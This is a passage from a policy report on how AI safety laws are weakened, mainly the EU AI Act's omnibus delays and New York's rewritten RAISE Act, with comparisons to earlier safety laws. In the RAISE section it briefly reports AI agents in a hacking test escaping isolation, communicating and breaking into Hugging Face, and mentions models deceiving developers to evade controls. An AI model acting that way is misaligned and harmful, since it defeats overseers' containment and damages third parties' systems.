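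Some of the postponed duties can be met without a standard. An employer can tell job applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them without knowing how to measure the system's accuracy. The amendments postponed this duty too, just as New York City delayed its notice requirement while it worked out the details of its audits. Legislators could have postponed only the technical requirements and let the simpler duties take effect.

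The delay for stand-alone systems is therefore partly a correction and partly erosion. The missing standards were a problem that became clear after the 2024 vote. But companies do not have to do anything in return for the extra 16 months, and many of the systems had never faced an AI-specific safety check, though general laws on privacy and discrimination still apply to them. The delay for products is easier to defend, since other EU safety rules apply to a lift or a medical device in the meantime.

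### The other changes

| Change | Route of weakening | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower "safety component" | Narrowing | Mostly a correction |
| Machinery moved to its own law | Narrowing | Depends on rules due by August 2028 |
| Duties that overlap with other product laws | Narrowing | Depends on rules due by August 2027 |
| AI literacy | Lighter duties | Minor erosion |
| Registration of exempt systems | Lighter duties | Minor erosion |
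| Relief for mid-sized firms | Lighter duties | Erosion, mainly through lower fines |
| Marking AI-generated content | Postponement | Minor erosion, now over |
| More power for the AI Office | Enforcement shift in form | Probably stronger, if the office has enough staff |
| Bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | Stronger |

**Safety components.** AI in a regulated product generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside check. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves convenience or efficiency, such as an AI system that schedules lifts to shorten queues, no longer counts. Developers determine the purpose of their own systems, so they might describe a safety feature as a convenience. But the act still covers any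 component whose failure would endanger people, whatever the developer calls it, so this loophole is much smaller than the one in New York's hiring law.

**Machinery and other products.** AI in machines now falls mainly under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation that give consistent protection and apply by 2 August 2028. If it misses the date, no default requirements take effect, so machinery could lack some AI requirements. For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing rules give equal protection, and may then limit the matching duties in the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament had wanted to remove all of these product laws from the act's direct application, as happened with machinery.

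**AI literacy.** The original act required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission proposed dropping this duty and having governments encourage training instead. Parliament objected, and the final version requires companies to "take measures to support" AI literacy without guaranteeing any particular level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that companies using high-risk systems still have more specific training duties under another article, although those now start later too.

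**Registration.** A developer may decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system is used in a sensitive field, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must then record its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish the database entry, which would have left outsiders unable to tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law, as in New York. The final text keeps the entry but drops the summary of the developer's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment. Journalists and researchers can see that a company claimed an exemption, but they will find it harder to judge whether the claim was right.

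**Mid-sized firms.** Small companies already had simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The omnibus gives similar treatment to firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The maximum fine for most violations is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For mid-sized firms, it is now whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €150 million would therefore face a maximum of €4.5 million instead of €15 million. The lower maximum does not apply to banned practices. A system that wrongly rejects loan applicants harms them equally whatever the size of its developer, so this change is hard to justify as a correction.

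**Marking AI-generated content.** Companies must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them. The Commission proposed giving systems already on sale until February 2027 to comply, Parliament wanted November 2026, and they settled on 2 December 2026. Systems launched since 2 August 2026 never had a grace period.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that already supervised general-purpose models, now also has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep control in areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, courts and finance. If they suspect a violation by a company the office supervises, they can ask the office to act, and it must answer within four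 months.

Moving enforcement to a single specialised office may strengthen it here, although moving enforcement often weakens it. The office is probably better placed to investigate a company like Google than 27 national authorities, several of which were not set up on time. The omnibus also lets the office inspect premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them transferred from other work. The law promises "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the annual budget, where a future shortfall would be easy to miss. Centralisation also means that political pressure on one institution could now stop enforcement across the whole EU.

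### What became stricter

The Commission's proposal contained no new bans. Parliament and the Council added two after a scandal over sexual images made with Grok, xAI's model, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. Since 2 December 2026, the act has banned AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that create child sexual abuse material.

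The ban covers apps sold for this purpose, but a company also breaks it by selling a general image generator without reasonable safeguards if users can predictably and repeatedly produce such material with it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the material. The ban puts a meaningful safety duty on developers, although many of the acts involved were already crimes.

Legislators also reversed part of the proposal on personal data. Developers sometimes need sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, to find out whether a system is biased. The omnibus lets many more companies use it for this, but Parliament and the Council insisted that the use be "strictly necessary", not just "necessary" as the Commission had proposed.

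### Why the rules for general-purpose models survived

The omnibus did not change the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, but it removed the Commission's power to give a voluntary code of practice general validity across the EU, which might have extended the code to companies that had not signed it. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026.

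Decent evidence supports part of the explanation. The duties had applied since August 2025, so delaying them would have meant suspending rules already in force. The main argument for postponing the high-risk rules didn't fit these duties either, because companies already had a code of practice to follow, and the Commission's proposal listed that code among the things making the law clearer. Companies had asked for a pause on the duties in July 2025, but the Commission let them start anyway.

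Other explanations are conjecture, because the public record of the negotiations does little to show which are true. Some companies had already paid for compliance and signed the code, so they may have had little interest in reopening the subject. The Commission enforces these duties itself and may not have wanted to give up a new power. Legislators had an August deadline and may have wanted to avoid another fight. The omnibus barely tested the model rules, so it does not show that they have especially strong political protection.

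### The arguments over the omnibus

The Commission argued that the missing standards would raise costs and slow innovation without making anyone safer. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million, less than one euro per EU resident. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and offered no options that could "meaningfully be tested and compared". That claim looks weak in hindsight, because Parliament and the Council soon replaced the main option with a different one.

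Industry's best argument was that a company that builds its own compliance system in 2026 may have to rebuild it when the standards arrive, and small companies can least afford to do this twice. This supports a delay until standards exist and companies have had some time to adapt, but it doesn't justify lowering a firm's maximum fine.

Parliament's two lead negotiators stressed different things. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, as saying the deal would make the rules "more workable in practice" and help European start-ups. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, emphasised the ban on sexual deepfakes.

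More than 120 civil society organisations called the Commission's wider digital plans, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. That description exaggerates the effect of the final AI omnibus, since most of the act survived and Parliament undid some of the worst proposals. But the critics had a good point about the people affected. If a faulty system wrongly rejects someone for a job in 2027, that person loses protection the EU had promised them, and the delayed rules will start too late to help.

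The EU's data protection authorities made a more detailed case in January 2026. They opposed abolishing the database entry and wanted to keep the literacy duty and the strict test for sensitive data. All three survived in some form. These authorities had an official right to comment, expert staff and a reason to read the annexes, which makes them a little like the insurers who defended the airbag rule. They also raised concerns about the delay itself, but with less success.

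### The medical device precedent

The EU had already been through something similar with medical devices. In 2010 French authorities discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. A notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system without detecting the fraud. The EU responded with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which required better evidence from manufacturers and set much stricter rules for notified bodies.

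The stricter requirements also meant that few notified bodies qualified in time. The law's start date and its deadlines for older devices then moved several times:

| When | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Start date moved from May 2020 to May 2021 | The pandemic |
| March 2023 | Deadline for many older devices moved from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk | Too few assessments |
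| December 2025 | Commission proposed a broad revision | Cost, delays and fear of shortages |

By October 2022 manufacturers had applied for about 8,100 certificates under the new law, and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Without an extension, hospitals might have lost devices that patients needed, so the 2023 delay was largely a correction.

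It also came with conditions. To get the extra time, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024, sign a contract with one by that September, and follow the new rules on monitoring devices already in use. The AI omnibus sets no comparable conditions. It could have required developers of high-risk systems to publish a basic risk assessment by the original date, or to register their plans for compliance. This would have given authorities some information and made it harder for companies to spend the extra months waiting for another delay.

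The medical device law also shows how an extension can lead to a deeper revision. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and rely on periodic reviews instead. It would also remove medical devices, including AI that helps diagnose patients, from the direct reach of the AI Act's high-risk rules. The omnibus did this for machinery but not for medical devices. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal. One precedent cannot show that the AI Act will follow the same path, but both laws need skilled assessors who take years to train, and postponing a deadline does not by itself provide more of them.

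### How quiet was it?

The omnibus process was open in most respects. Three consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, and a later one drew 513. Members of Parliament voted by name, and Parliament put "delayed application" in the headline of its press release. Politicians claimed credit for simplifying the law. This openness fits active dismantling better than any of the hidden strategies, at least for the changes that reduced protection.

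The causes of the delay attracted much less attention than the delay itself. Over two years, technical committees fell behind on the standards and ministries did not name national authorities, though no one had voted for either outcome. By the time the Commission made its proposal, less than nine months before the deadline, legislators had few good alternatives.

Some details also appeared late and out of public view. The three institutions negotiate final texts in private, using a table that sets their positions side by side. In the table of 8 May 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the passage explaining the Commission's new power to limit overlapping duties appears only in the column for the draft agreement. Parliament had openly asked for lighter duties on the products affected, so the aim was public, but the method seems to have come from the private talks. A copy of the 228-page table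 is on the website of vbw, a Bavarian business association, where few of the people who will be subject to high-risk systems are likely to have seen it.

The next decisions will be harder to follow. By August 2027 the Commission must list the products and duties it wants to exempt because of overlap, and the requirements for machinery come after that. Parliament or the Council can block the list within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If neither objects, the list becomes law without a vote.

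## New York's frontier AI law, rewritten between passage and effect

New York agreed in private talks to rewrite its law on frontier AI before the governor had signed it, whereas the EU amended its AI Act through public votes and consultations. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. That version banned large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after legislative leaders had promised to replace it. The replacement became law on 27 March 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. It has no deployment ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large. But it creates a specialised oversight office funded by developers, which neither New York City's hiring law nor Colorado's AI Act had.

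### How a chapter amendment works

By custom, New York's legislature holds on to a bill until the governor asks for it. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* explains that the governor can wait until the end of the year to decide on a controversial bill. In the meantime she can ask for a *chapter amendment*, a second bill that changes the first:

1. The governor negotiates changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor, who know that she may otherwise veto it.
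2. Once they agree, she signs the original bill exactly as the legislature passed it, usually with a memo outlining the changes to come.
3. The sponsor introduces the changes as a new bill, and the public can read them for the first time.
4. Both houses pass the new bill and the governor signs it.

The agreement is not legally binding, and signing memos sometimes leave out specifics, according to Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023). Legislators could in theory refuse to pass the changes after the governor signs the bill, leaving the original law as it was. But they have a strong reason to honor the agreement, because they will want her to sign other bills the following year.

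A column in the Rockland County Business Journal defends chapter amendments as a way to fix technical problems while keeping a law's main goal. Many probably do that. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) criticizes the process as a second, secretive negotiation that few people notice, and reports that Hochul has used it more than any governor before her.

The RAISE Act attracted more attention than most bills, but it still competed for attention with many others. WRVO's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Hochul signed 73 bills and vetoed 49 as the week of the signing ended. The text of the RAISE amendment became public on 8 January, 20 days after she signed the original. The Senate passed it on 28 January and the Assembly on 11 March, in recorded votes on a deal that legislative leaders had already made.

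This comes close to arena shifting, because the real decision moved from the legislature to a small private negotiation. It also let Hochul claim credit for the law while weakening it. She wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation".

The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after signing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Hochul signed the replacement eight days later. On paper, New York therefore seems to have banned unreasonably risky frontier models for about a week, though developers who knew about the deal had little reason to respond to the ban.

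### The texts compared

The June and December texts are identical, so the table shows the three stages in two columns. Its sources are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the replacement, the Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026).

| Provision | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 | Assessment |
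|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Erosion |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | Lost before passage |
| Large developer | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Mostly narrowing |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Erosion |
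| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including near misses | Within 72 hours, mostly after someone is hurt | Erosion |
| Safety plan | Five general elements | Ten specific topics | Mostly a correction |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office with fees and rulemaking power; attorney general still sues | Stronger |
| Start date | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Postponement, partly a correction |

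The legislature dropped the audit requirement before it passed the bill in June, so Hochul's negotiators did not remove it. Accounts of the law disagree about the timing, but the printed versions of the bill show the change. An earlier draft, published by the New York State Senate, required each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted report. It also protected employees who warned about dangerous models. The version passed in June has neither provision.

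The final law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far third parties were involved in assessing each new model. But a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it had used very little outside help. The amendment also dropped the June text's requirement that developers keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, so a future auditor would have less to check.

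### From a legal standard to a company's own plan

The June text defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. A large developer could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, even if the developer had thoroughly documented the danger. "Deploy" included using the model inside the company for anything other than developing or testing models, so the ban probably covered some internal use.

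Critics objected to the word "unreasonable". The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the word gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion. The objection has some merit, because there is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. But American courts routinely decide whether people have acted reasonably, and a judge would have made the final decision. Legislators could also have defined the term, or let an expert agency define it, instead of deleting the ban.

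The final law still requires companies to write a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework", publish it and follow it. If a company promises in its plan not to release a model above a certain level of risk, and then releases one, the attorney general can sue. This does constrain companies, and the final law is clearer than the June text about what the plan must cover. But each company sets its own level and can change it. The law gives it 30 days to publish a changed plan with a justification, so it could apparently loosen a limit, release the model and explain the change afterwards.

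The ban mattered because it was the only part of the June text that could have stopped a company from releasing a model whose dangers it had openly described. The other main duties were to write, publish and report things. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called the text "centrally a transparency bill" in a close reading, *RTFB the RAISE Act*, and the loss looks smaller to people who never thought the ban was central.

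### Who counts as large, and what a violation costs

Suppose a start-up has spent $800 million of investors' money training models and has $50 million in annual revenue. The June text would have made it a large developer, subject to every duty in the act. Under the final law, it only has to publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't need a safety plan, and it can't be fined under the act even if it ignores its remaining duties, because the act lets the attorney general fine only large developers. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) makes the same point about companies with a lot of capital and little revenue, and adds that the June test would have covered more Chinese developers.

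The new definition is broader in one respect. Both texts cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but the June text generally also required that the computing cost over $100 million. As chips improve, computing gets cheaper, so later models could have fallen below that figure without anyone changing the law. The amendment removed the cost condition. But it also removed a clause covering smaller models that developers train on the output of larger ones.

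No safety argument supports the lower fines. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in under three hours, and the original $30 million in little more than a day. Removing the attorney general's express power to ask a court for an injunction may be more serious, because an injunction could have kept a dangerous model off the market. The new article mentions only fines, although the attorney general may be able to seek an injunction under other state laws.

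### Seventy-two hours, but for fewer incidents

The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, count 72-hour reporting among their main successes. They have a case, because Hochul's opening offer nearly copied California's law, which gives companies 15 days. But the June text already had the 72-hour limit and covered more incidents.

The bill as passed required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final law, developers must report a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, they must also report harm that amounts to a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows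 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the June text, this would very likely have been reportable as a failure of controls. Under the final law, whether it was reportable would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute both points long after the 72-hour reporting deadline had passed.

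Regulators most need reports of near misses, because these arrive while there is still time to prevent an accident. The narrower definition is therefore a considerable loss, but it is easy to overlook because the law kept its 72-hour reporting deadline.

The final law requires one useful report that the June text did not. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the new office, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Narayan notes that companies often run their most advanced models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

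### Why Hochul wanted a rewrite

Hochul objected in her signing memo that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendment adds some specificity, for instance by naming the crimes that count and the topics a safety plan must cover.

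Her other reason was alignment with California, whose governor had signed a similar law on 29 September, after New York's vote but before Hochul signed. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed this as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in a 2025 statement. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical safety plans and transparency reports. That saves companies work with little loss to the public, so alignment is a good reason to share definitions and forms. It is a poor reason to cut penalties by 90%, because a company can obey two laws with different fines. New York's deployment ban also did not conflict with anything in California's law.

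Lobbying probably explains much of the rest. TechCrunch's *New York governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the tech industry lobbied her. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors described "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". They had an interest in making their opponents sound formidable, but Berman and Oberfield (2025), two lawyers writing in the New York Law Journal, concluded in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* that the amendments had considerably dampened the bill's reach. President Trump had also signed his order against state AI laws eight days before Hochul signed the bill, though she had proposed her changes before his order.

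Both sponsors treated the outcome as a victory. Bores said they had shown that California's law "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their view is fair if the alternative was a copy of California's law or a veto. But compared with the bill both houses had passed, the final law weakened the duties more than it strengthened them, and its gains were mostly in enforcement.

### What the new office can restore

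The amendment creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. To develop or operate frontier models in New York, large developers must register with the office every two years and pay a share of its direct and indirect costs. This makes the office harder to underfund than enforcement was in New York City or Colorado. Critics might complain, as they have in aviation, that the regulator grows too close to the firms it depends on. But a developer can't withhold its payment or choose another regulator, so the arrangement is much safer than letting a company hire and promote its own inspectors.

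The office may write rules to implement the law and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could probably use this power to recover some of what the amendment removed:

- **Near misses.** The office could require developers to report stolen weights or failed controls even if nobody was hurt.
- **Access to safety plans.** The June text let state officials see nearly unredacted plans on request. The amendment expressly suggests a rule requiring developers to send their plans to the office, though it leaves open how much they could redact.
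- **Test records.** A rule could ask for more detail about how developers tested a model.

A rule requiring audits would be harder to defend in court, because hiring an auditor goes beyond reporting information. The office could probably require developers to publish any audits they had commissioned. It almost certainly cannot restore the deployment ban, the higher fines or the old definition of a large developer. The statute sets the fines and the definition, and a court would be very unlikely to let an agency revive a ban that the legislature had just repealed.

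The law also does not require the office to use this power. It sets no deadline for additional rules and has no hammer provision, and the office answers to a superintendent whom the governor appoints. Another clause lets the office accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of New York's. The federal rule must be about as strict or stricter, and the office must withdraw its approval if that changes, but an unsympathetic superintendent could be lenient in deciding whether the federal rule is strict enough. From January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report, which at least gives it a regular chance to recommend changes to the law.

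### Preparations as of December 2026

New York had begun building this system by early December. The new office is named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported that more full-time employees would join within months.

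DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce this and other AI safety laws and said she was hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The state has prepared far more seriously than New York City did for its hiring law. But a single full-time hire three months before the law takes effect is a late start, because the nine-month postponement was supposed to leave time for this work.

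Hochul has meanwhile moved towards stricter rules. In September, after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. On 24 November she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). DIGIT's power to demand information probably does not let it require a kill switch, so the legislature would have to pass another bill.

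## Which design features kept safety laws intact

New York's leaders rewrote the RAISE Act in private, while Colorado's legislature dismantled its AI Act in recorded votes. The eight laws differ just as much in who weakened them and what, if anything, made that harder.

| Law | Main routes of weakening | Who decided | How visible | What resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash protection | Postponement, lighter duties | Transportation secretaries, NHTSA, Congress | Mostly open, though few noticed the 1974 latch | Insurers, the Supreme Court, a 1991 statute |
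| Clean Air Act | Postponement, narrowing, lighter duties | Congress, EPA | Mostly open, except for lost staff | Precise wording, courts, California until 2025 |
| US hazardous waste | Postponement, narrowing | EPA before 1984, Congress in 1996 | Quiet before 1984 | Automatic bans |
| Aircraft certification | Enforcement shift, narrowing | FAA, Congress | Quiet until the crashes | Very little until 346 people had died |
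| New York City hiring law | Postponement, narrowing, lighter duties | The city's consumer department | Public drafts, but almost invisible enforcement | A state audit, with limited effect so far |
| Colorado AI Act | Postponement, lighter duties, narrowing | Legislature and governor | Open | Disagreement among its critics, for a while |
| EU AI Act | Postponement, narrowing, lighter duties | Commission, Parliament, Council | Open, except for the late standards | Parliament and data protection authorities, on some points |
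| RAISE Act | Lighter duties, narrowing, postponement | Governor and legislative leaders | A private deal, then recorded votes | The sponsors, on some points |

Postponement and narrowing each appear in seven of the eight cases. Drift, in which a law fades without any decision, is almost absent, probably because such laws rarely get onto a list like this one. In every case except aircraft certification, someone weakened part of the law before firms had to comply with that part.

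Quiet changes were less common than one might expect from the theory of blame avoidance. Classifying each case by the change that weakened protection most gives four open cases (cars, clean air, Colorado and the EU), three quiet ones (hazardous waste before 1984, aircraft and New York City), and one in between (the RAISE Act). This count rests on judgement, and it probably understates the quiet changes, since researchers can write about a repeal much more easily than about inspections that never took place.

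### How often laws weaken

These cases were chosen because the laws changed, so they can't show how common weakening is. Gravey and Jordan studied EU environmental policy more broadly from 1992 to 2016, a field that had grown to more than 400 laws. They found that governments and Commission presidents talked about cutting these laws for almost 25 years but did little cutting. In 2001 the Commission set out to cut the number of existing EU policies by 25% by 2005. It missed the target and blamed the Council and Parliament for not supporting the effort.

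Gravey and Jordan attribute this mostly to symbolic gestures in the 1990s, and later to too few governments and commissioners agreeing on what to cut. Public opposition stopped a cut only once. When the Commission reviewed its laws on birds and natural habitats, environmental groups persuaded more than 500,000 people to respond, and in December 2016 the Commission declared both laws fit for purpose.

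The laws survived mainly because so many people had to agree to change them. That protection depended heavily on the Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation and had long seen such cuts as a threat to European integration. But by 2016 it had started to present them as a way to save the EU from its critics. Gravey and Jordan warned that this left only the greener governments and Parliament to resist cuts. The AI omnibus fits their warning, because the Commission, Parliament and the Council all wanted a delay, and the law went from proposal to publication in about eight months.

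This record covers what legislators did to the laws themselves, so it would not include the kind of weakening in technical measures that Pollex and Lenschow found in the rules for greener products.

American programmes seem to change more often. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and elimination, especially when control of Congress changed party, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, according to this research, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. Over the decade, the chance is 34% to 40%. The figure covers federal programmes of every kind, many of which mainly spend money, so it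 is only a rough guide for safety rules.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long significant American laws last before Congress amends them. They found that laws passed by strong, unified coalitions last longer than those passed by diverse ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage both make a later amendment more likely. According to a summary of their follow-up project in Grantome, a database of research grants, less divisive and less complex laws also last longer. Their measure counts amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, so going longer without amendment is not always good for the people a law protects.

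Two of the AI laws fit this finding poorly. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship in Colorado and New York, yet they weakened their own laws within two years. The research covers Congress, and state politics may work differently. A shared party label can also hide disagreements like the one between Governor Polis and Democratic legislators in Colorado.

Outright repeal depends more on party politics. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) searched newspapers and reference books for major repeals between 1877 and 2012, then modelled how long laws survive. Repeals were most likely when the majority party was united and had spent a long time out of power. When Republicans took over Congress in 1995, after many years in the minority, a typical increase in their unity would have roughly tripled the chance of a repeal. The same increase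 made no difference for a party that had held both chambers throughout the previous decade.

The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, shows that counting repeals can understate how much a law has been weakened. Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse*, starts from the Republicans' failure to repeal most of it in 2017, after more than fifty symbolic votes. But Scheffler (2024) lists several of the law's most consequential provisions that Congress or the courts have since removed or cut back, some before they took effect and some with little publicity. Scheffler attributes these losses partly to choices that helped the law pass but made it easier to undo.

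### Why safety rules win few defenders

*Policy feedback*, the way a law in force creates its own supporters or opponents, explains some of these differences. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of Jordan and Moore's (2020) study of how EU climate policies gain and lose support, *Durable by Design*, describes two ways this happens. A policy can give people money or influence they will fight to keep, and it can change what people notice and believe about the government. American pensions did both. They gave older people the means to take part in politics and a good reason to do so. Older voters and their organisations then fought off cuts and won more generous benefits, which strengthened these groups further.

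Regulated firms usually know what a safety rule costs them, while few of the people it protects can tell that it helped. A driver may be grateful for an airbag that opened, but is unlikely to know when an inspection has prevented a crash. *The Quest for Durability* reports that voters tend to credit the market for benefits that reach them through private companies. Most safety features come as part of products people buy, so voters probably credit the market for those too.

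Rules can still gain supporters if they change what firms want. Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* compares American reforms that lasted with others that Congress undid. According to a description from Brown University, the reforms that lasted broke up the old network of interest groups and officials, and often relied on market competition after that. As part of airline deregulation, for example, Congress closed the agency that had set fares and routes, so airlines that wanted the old protection had no agency to ask for it.

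The 1996 farm subsidy reform, by contrast, did not last. Congress decided to end subsidies for major crops, but farmers stayed organised and it reversed the decision within a few years (Landy and Levin, 2016, *Creating Competitive Markets*). Reforms to government purchasing had mixed results. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports Patashnik's view that the reforms won over career officials and new technology suppliers, but the old interest groups remained, including lawyers who made a living from disputing contracts.

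This lesson is hard to apply to safety laws. A government can abolish an agency that sets air fares, but it needs carmakers and airlines to keep operating under the new rules. Even a new group of supporters may not be enough to protect a law. Patashnik and Zelizer argue in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that a law's effect on later politics depends on what politicians and interest groups do after it passes. Their example is the 1986 tax reform, which closed many loopholes. George H. W. Bush was vice president when it passed, but as president he pushed for new ones.

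### What lock-in can and cannot do

Jordan and Moore distinguish *durability devices*, which make a policy harder to undo, from *flexibility devices*, which allow planned changes. Durability devices include long-term targets, regular public reports, independent agencies and rules that force firms to make large early investments. Flexibility devices include scheduled reviews and monitoring. EU climate policy used both kinds. GOVTRAN's *Durable climate policies for turbulent times* describes a target of cutting emissions by 20% by 2020, supported by packages of laws and continual reports from an independent agency. It also suggests that biofuel policy drifted considerably.

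Jordan and Moore found that the most durable and effective policies combined both kinds of device. Survival alone proves little, because a policy may last only because it does so little that nobody opposes it. New York City's hiring law may be an example, since its text has not changed and employers have had little reason to attack it.

Most of the features below restrain an agency. A legislature can usually override them with another vote, though some make that vote more awkward or more public.

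### Automatic defaults

A hammer provision removes the benefit of delay. The best evidence comes from the hazardous waste law, under which the EPA met all five of its main land disposal deadlines. Agencies meet ordinary deadlines far less often.

The device can fail if the default is too harsh. Congress backed down over both the 1978 car emission limits and the MAX 10 because firms would have had to stop selling a major product. Firms facing the waste ban could have used methods that kept the waste out of the ground, although Congress never learned how strongly they would have objected. A default is therefore more believable if firms have a legal and affordable way to comply with it. The device also takes agency time away from other work, as the FDA found when it gave priority to food labels.

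### Lawsuits and the duty to give reasons

Outside parties can defend a rule that its own agency has abandoned if they have money, a reason to act and the right to sue. The insurers who challenged the airbag repeal had all three. They won because NHTSA had to explain its reversal and had ignored the obvious alternatives. The duty to explain made their case much stronger, but a court might never have examined NHTSA's reasons if the insurers had not paid to sue.

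Opponents of a law can also use the courts. Chrysler won a ruling that helped delay passive restraints, and xAI's lawsuit led to the order that still stops Colorado from enforcing its law. According to the summary of Maltzman and Shipan's project, laws reach the courts sooner when they are divisive and complex or when Congress passed them under divided government. Many new safety laws probably fit at least part of that description.

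The duty to explain also leaves gaps. After losing in the Supreme Court, the Department of Transportation suspended the passive restraint rule for a year. The duty does not apply to Congress, which gave no comparable explanation when it cancelled California's waivers in 2025. The duty also slows good changes as well as bad ones. Dozens of children had died by the time NHTSA finished the procedure that let carmakers fit gentler airbags.

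### Detail in the statute

An agency cannot easily narrow a duty that the legislature has spelled out. The words "any physical change" protected the Clean Air Act from a large exemption, while the word "substantially" in a New York City law made it far easier for the city's consumer department to narrow what the law required.

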